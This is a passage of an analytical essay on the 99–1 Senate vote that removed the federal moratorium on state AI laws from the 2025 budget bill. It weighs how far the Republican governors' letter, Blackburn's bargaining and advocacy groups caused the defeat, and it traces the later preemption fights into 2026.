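Blackburn thanked him for his work but said there had been "problems with the language". She regretted that they had not found a compromise to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. Most of her short speech was about Congress's failures. Congress had passed neither an online privacy law nor the NO FAKES Act, her bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people, and she said the states had acted where Congress had not. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said. Then she asked for a recorded vote.

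The Senate began voting on amendment 2814 at 4:09 a.m. and adopted it at 4:24 by 99 votes to 1 (record vote 363). Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Bernie Moreno also voted to strike it, though he had defended it on the ground that AI operates across state borders. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. He had announced his retirement two days earlier while fighting his party over the bill's Medicaid cuts, and he did not speak in the debate on the amendment. His vote had nothing to do with AI, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary written soon afterwards.

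The same commentary quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium. Chilson called the 99–1 vote "a procedural effort by leadership" to reunite Republicans before the final vote on the bill. He denied that it was a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding their opinion reveal it once others do. The commentary's writer took Chilson's account to mean that senators were saving face, and found it believable.

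Chilson had an interest in downplaying the defeat, and the Record does not show what leaders told their members, but his account fits what happened on the floor. Cruz had just tried to spare his colleagues a recorded vote, which would have made little sense if they were eager to oppose him. Leaders did need unity, since the whole bill passed only 51–50 at 12:02 p.m. that day, with three Republicans against it and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Once the amendment had 51 certain votes, a senator who favoured the moratorium could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have given an opponent material for an advertisement about protecting AI companies from child safety laws.

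The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it, five had signed on to an amendment or publicly promised to support removal, Johnson had spoken against it, and Cornyn had expressed doubts. The other 45 included the provision's author, at least one of its open defenders, and an unknown number of senators who would have kept it if Blackburn had not withdrawn from the deal.

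## How much the letter contributed to the defeat

If the governors' letter changed the outcome, it must have done so before the 99–1 vote, because Cruz had already lost by then. It could have moved one of the few Republicans among the first 51 votes against the moratorium, or persuaded Thune or Trump not to fight for it.

### Evidence for the letter's influence

Blackburn mentioned the governors twice when she explained the result. Brodkin (2025) reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that in her floor speech she named them first among the people a compromise had failed to protect. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) wrote that 17 Republican governors and 37 state attorneys general had spoken out before the vote. She also praised Sanders by name and described the AI laws of three states, Tennessee, Arkansas and North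 Dakota, whose governors had all signed the letter.

Neither mention is strong evidence that the letter influenced Sen. Marsha Blackburn. Governors outrank state legislators, so a speaker might name them first out of courtesy, and Blackburn did not say in either place that the letter had changed her mind. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from her office on the day of the vote, said that the moratorium would have let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". It did not mention the governors, and the only Tennessee official it quoted in support was Attorney General Skrmetti, not Governor Lee.

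Opponents of the moratorium thought the letter was useful. Cantwell's staff put an excerpt from it at the top of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, above statements from 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators and the conservative Heritage Foundation. When the compromise appeared, the committee's Democrats collected objections from groups, one of which reminded senators that 17 Republican governors had written to them. Democratic senators already opposed the moratorium, so these appeals were presumably aimed at Republicans.

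The governors' letter had an advantage over the other protests with that audience. The attorneys general and legislators came from both parties, so a Republican who cited them could appear to be siding with Democrats against the president. The governors were all Republicans who had endorsed both Trump's bill and his aim of American AI dominance. A nervous senator could cite them to show that voting against the moratorium did not mean opposing Trump. This is the most plausible way the letter could have helped, but no senator seems to have said publicly that it did.

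Several early accounts list the governors among the causes of the defeat. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) named them first among the conservatives whose campaign "had been eroding support" before the final vote. In *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Kohler (2025) described a "collapse of majority-party support" and cited the governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline Republicans. Both accounts show that governors opposed the moratorium, but neither links any vote to them. Sanders called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors", though she credited Blackburn with "leading the charge", according to an AP story carried by the Nashville radio station WPLN.

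### The senators who broke with Cruz

Of the 53 Republicans in the Senate, 32, including Thune, came from the signatories' states. Sixteen of the seventeen states had two Republican senators each, and Georgia had none. If governors were influencing their own senators, Republicans from these states should have been more likely than other Republican senators to oppose the moratorium.

The table lists the seven Republicans who had opposed the moratorium, or whom reporters expected to vote against it, before Cruz gave up. The earlier account of the vote names six of them. News From The States adds the seventh, Jerry Moran of Kansas.

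| Senator | State | Home governor | Publicly opposed before the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Tennessee | Signed | Yes |
| Josh Hawley | Missouri | Signed | Yes |
| Lisa Murkowski | Alaska | Signed | Not known |
| Rand Paul | Kentucky | Democrat | Yes |
| Ron Johnson | Wisconsin | Democrat | Yes |
| Susan Collins | Maine | Democrat | Not known |
| Jerry Moran | Kansas | Democrat | Not known |

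Three of the 32 Republican senators from signatory states were on this list (9 percent), compared with four of the 21 from other states (19 percent). This pattern gives no sign that the letter had an effect, but seven senators are too few to rule one out.

The dates are also evidence against the letter's influence. Blackburn had denounced the moratorium with Cantwell nine days before the governors wrote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Hawley was "one of the first lawmakers" to demand the moratorium's removal, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

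Murkowski is the senator most likely to have been influenced by the letter, since her governor signed it and she joined the amendment late. But she was willing to defy her party without a governor's encouragement. The Congressional Record shows that she and Collins also voted that night to remove the school voucher programme, which Cruz had defended on the floor.

Blackburn's bargaining is the best test of the letter's influence, because her position is on record before and after it. In the week before the letter, she offered Cruz a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and rules on children's online safety, according to Axios (2025). Two days after the letter, she accepted the five-year compromise. Negotiators rarely get their opening offer, so the worse terms don't show that the letter was useless to her. Still, she agreed to keep a provision that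 seventeen governors, including her own, had just asked Congress to delete.

Blackburn also had another reason to make the deal: she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. That weekend, the governors' request apparently mattered less to her than a bill she had worked on for years.

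The letter could still have contributed to her change of mind on Monday. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reported that she withdrew after an outcry from child safety advocates, House Republicans and "a cohort of Republican governors", who warned that the compromise still endangered consumers and children. If governors did protest against the new text, they had more influence than the letter alone would suggest. But the article named none of them, the letter came two days before the compromise, and most accounts of that Monday credit other people with changing her mind.

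### Rival claims of credit

The timing supports crediting Bannon and Davis, since Blackburn abandoned the deal after they spent a day attacking it. Davis also told AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, while Cruz, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, were pressing him to back the moratorium. If Trump listened, this may have mattered more than anything Bannon said to Blackburn, because a public demand from the president could have won back several senators at once. But the claim comes from Davis, who had good reason to exaggerate his role. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

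A second account credits lawyers with the defeat. Transformer reported that advocacy groups spent Monday sending Bullock and Arnold's analysis of the compromise to Senate leaders. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP wrote that a letter from 130 organizations appeared to have "sparked" Senator Marsha Blackburn's reversal. The letter made the same point as the analysis about the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden". By his account, Blackburn abandoned the compromise when Cruz refused to remove the phrase.

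This account fits the evidence best. It matches Blackburn's own complaint about the deal's language, and it explains why she could accept on Sunday what she rejected on Monday. The arguments for states' rights were the same on both days, but by Monday she had reason to think the exemptions might not work. It also fits much of what Bannon claimed. The lawyers gave her a reason to leave the deal and Bannon promised her political support if she did, and neither the reason nor the promise depended on the governors' letter.

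Child safety and creators' groups had a more gradual influence. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed to lawmakers to remove the provision, according to WPLN. Blackburn had spent years on bills to protect children and artists. It is hard to say how much these groups persuaded her in June 2025 and how much she already agreed with them, but she bargained mostly for terms they wanted.

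There is less reason to credit the other state officials with the defeat. The 40 attorneys general and 260 legislators wrote weeks before the governors did. Their letters may have helped to build opposition to the moratorium, but they were not enough to make Republican leaders drop it from the bill.

Some of the moratorium's supporters blamed their own side's handling of it. IAPP reported that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, whose committee wrote the House version, admitted he had not "socialized" the idea well enough among Republicans. Axios judged that tying the moratorium to broadband grants had "backfired" because it gave opponents another objection. Thierer, who first proposed a moratorium, told AP that Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor". That animus would also explain why senators from Kentucky and Wisconsin, whose states did not have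 Republican governors, opposed the moratorium as firmly as Hawley did.

### The role of concern about catastrophic risk

Several groups that worry about catastrophic AI risk worked hard against the moratorium. Transformer gave "a lot of credit" to Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reports that another such group, the Alliance for Secure AI, prepared advertisements to remind Fox News and Newsmax audiences of past warnings about AI "going rogue" from conservatives, including Cruz.

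The politicians who decided the matter hardly mentioned extreme risks from AI. Transformer concluded that the vote was a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and its writer bet that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports the first claim. Her deal with Cruz would have stopped participating states from enforcing such laws for five years, and she abandoned it out of concern for children and artists.

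The provision might have lost even with Blackburn's support. Some of its other Republican opponents might not have bothered to oppose a narrower measure, but a defender of states' rights could have objected to it just as strongly.

### Later attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise proposed adding preemption to the annual defense bill and Trump supported the idea. Sanders responded, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities." DeSantis, who had not signed the June letter, called using the defense bill "an insult to voters", as Nusca (2025) reported in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry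 is fighting a losing battle*.

The governors may have had less to do with this defeat than with the first, although it looked like a bigger victory for them because Trump had now openly taken the other side. In July supporters needed only Republican votes and could lose three of them. A defense bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters would have had to win over at least seven Democrats, whom Republican governors were unlikely to influence. Transformer attributed the defeat to a coalition of child safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party, AI safety advocates and the left, and did not mention governors.

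While the defense bill was still under discussion, the Financial Times reported that the White House was considering an order to withhold federal money from states that passed AI laws. In December, Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The funding restriction revived the pressure on states that Cruz had tried to write into law. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so MeriTalk overstated the order's effect when it wrote that it "preempted state AI legislation".

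Sanders and DeSantis objected to preemption only weeks before the order but did not stop it. This suggests that Republican governors have most influence when a few Republican senators can defeat a bill, as they could in July 2025, and much less when the president needs no votes. The order was also weaker than the moratorium, because a state could keep enforcing its laws until a court stopped it.

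In December 2025, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office announced a plan for federal AI rules that both Davis and Bannon endorsed (*Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The draft bill she released in March 2026 ran to nearly 300 pages and would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update. House Democrats responded with a bill to protect the states' power to regulate.

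Three of the people who did most to save state AI laws in July 2025 were therefore supporting a federal law that would replace some of those laws. This was consistent with their opposition to the moratorium. Blackburn had said all along that Congress could override the states once it had passed its own rules. But her bill shows that she did not accept the governors' broader claim that taking the power to regulate AI from the states went against the Founders' design.

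In April 2026 The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reported that the White House had also intervened directly against AI bills in Missouri and Tennessee, whose governors had both signed the 2025 letter. The Tennessee bill, by the Republican state senator Ken Yager, would have banned AI developers from making misleading statements about major safety risks and required them to publish child safety plans. On April 7 Yager told the state senate that the White House had called that morning. He then offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House" that narrowed the bill to child safety and transparent reporting.
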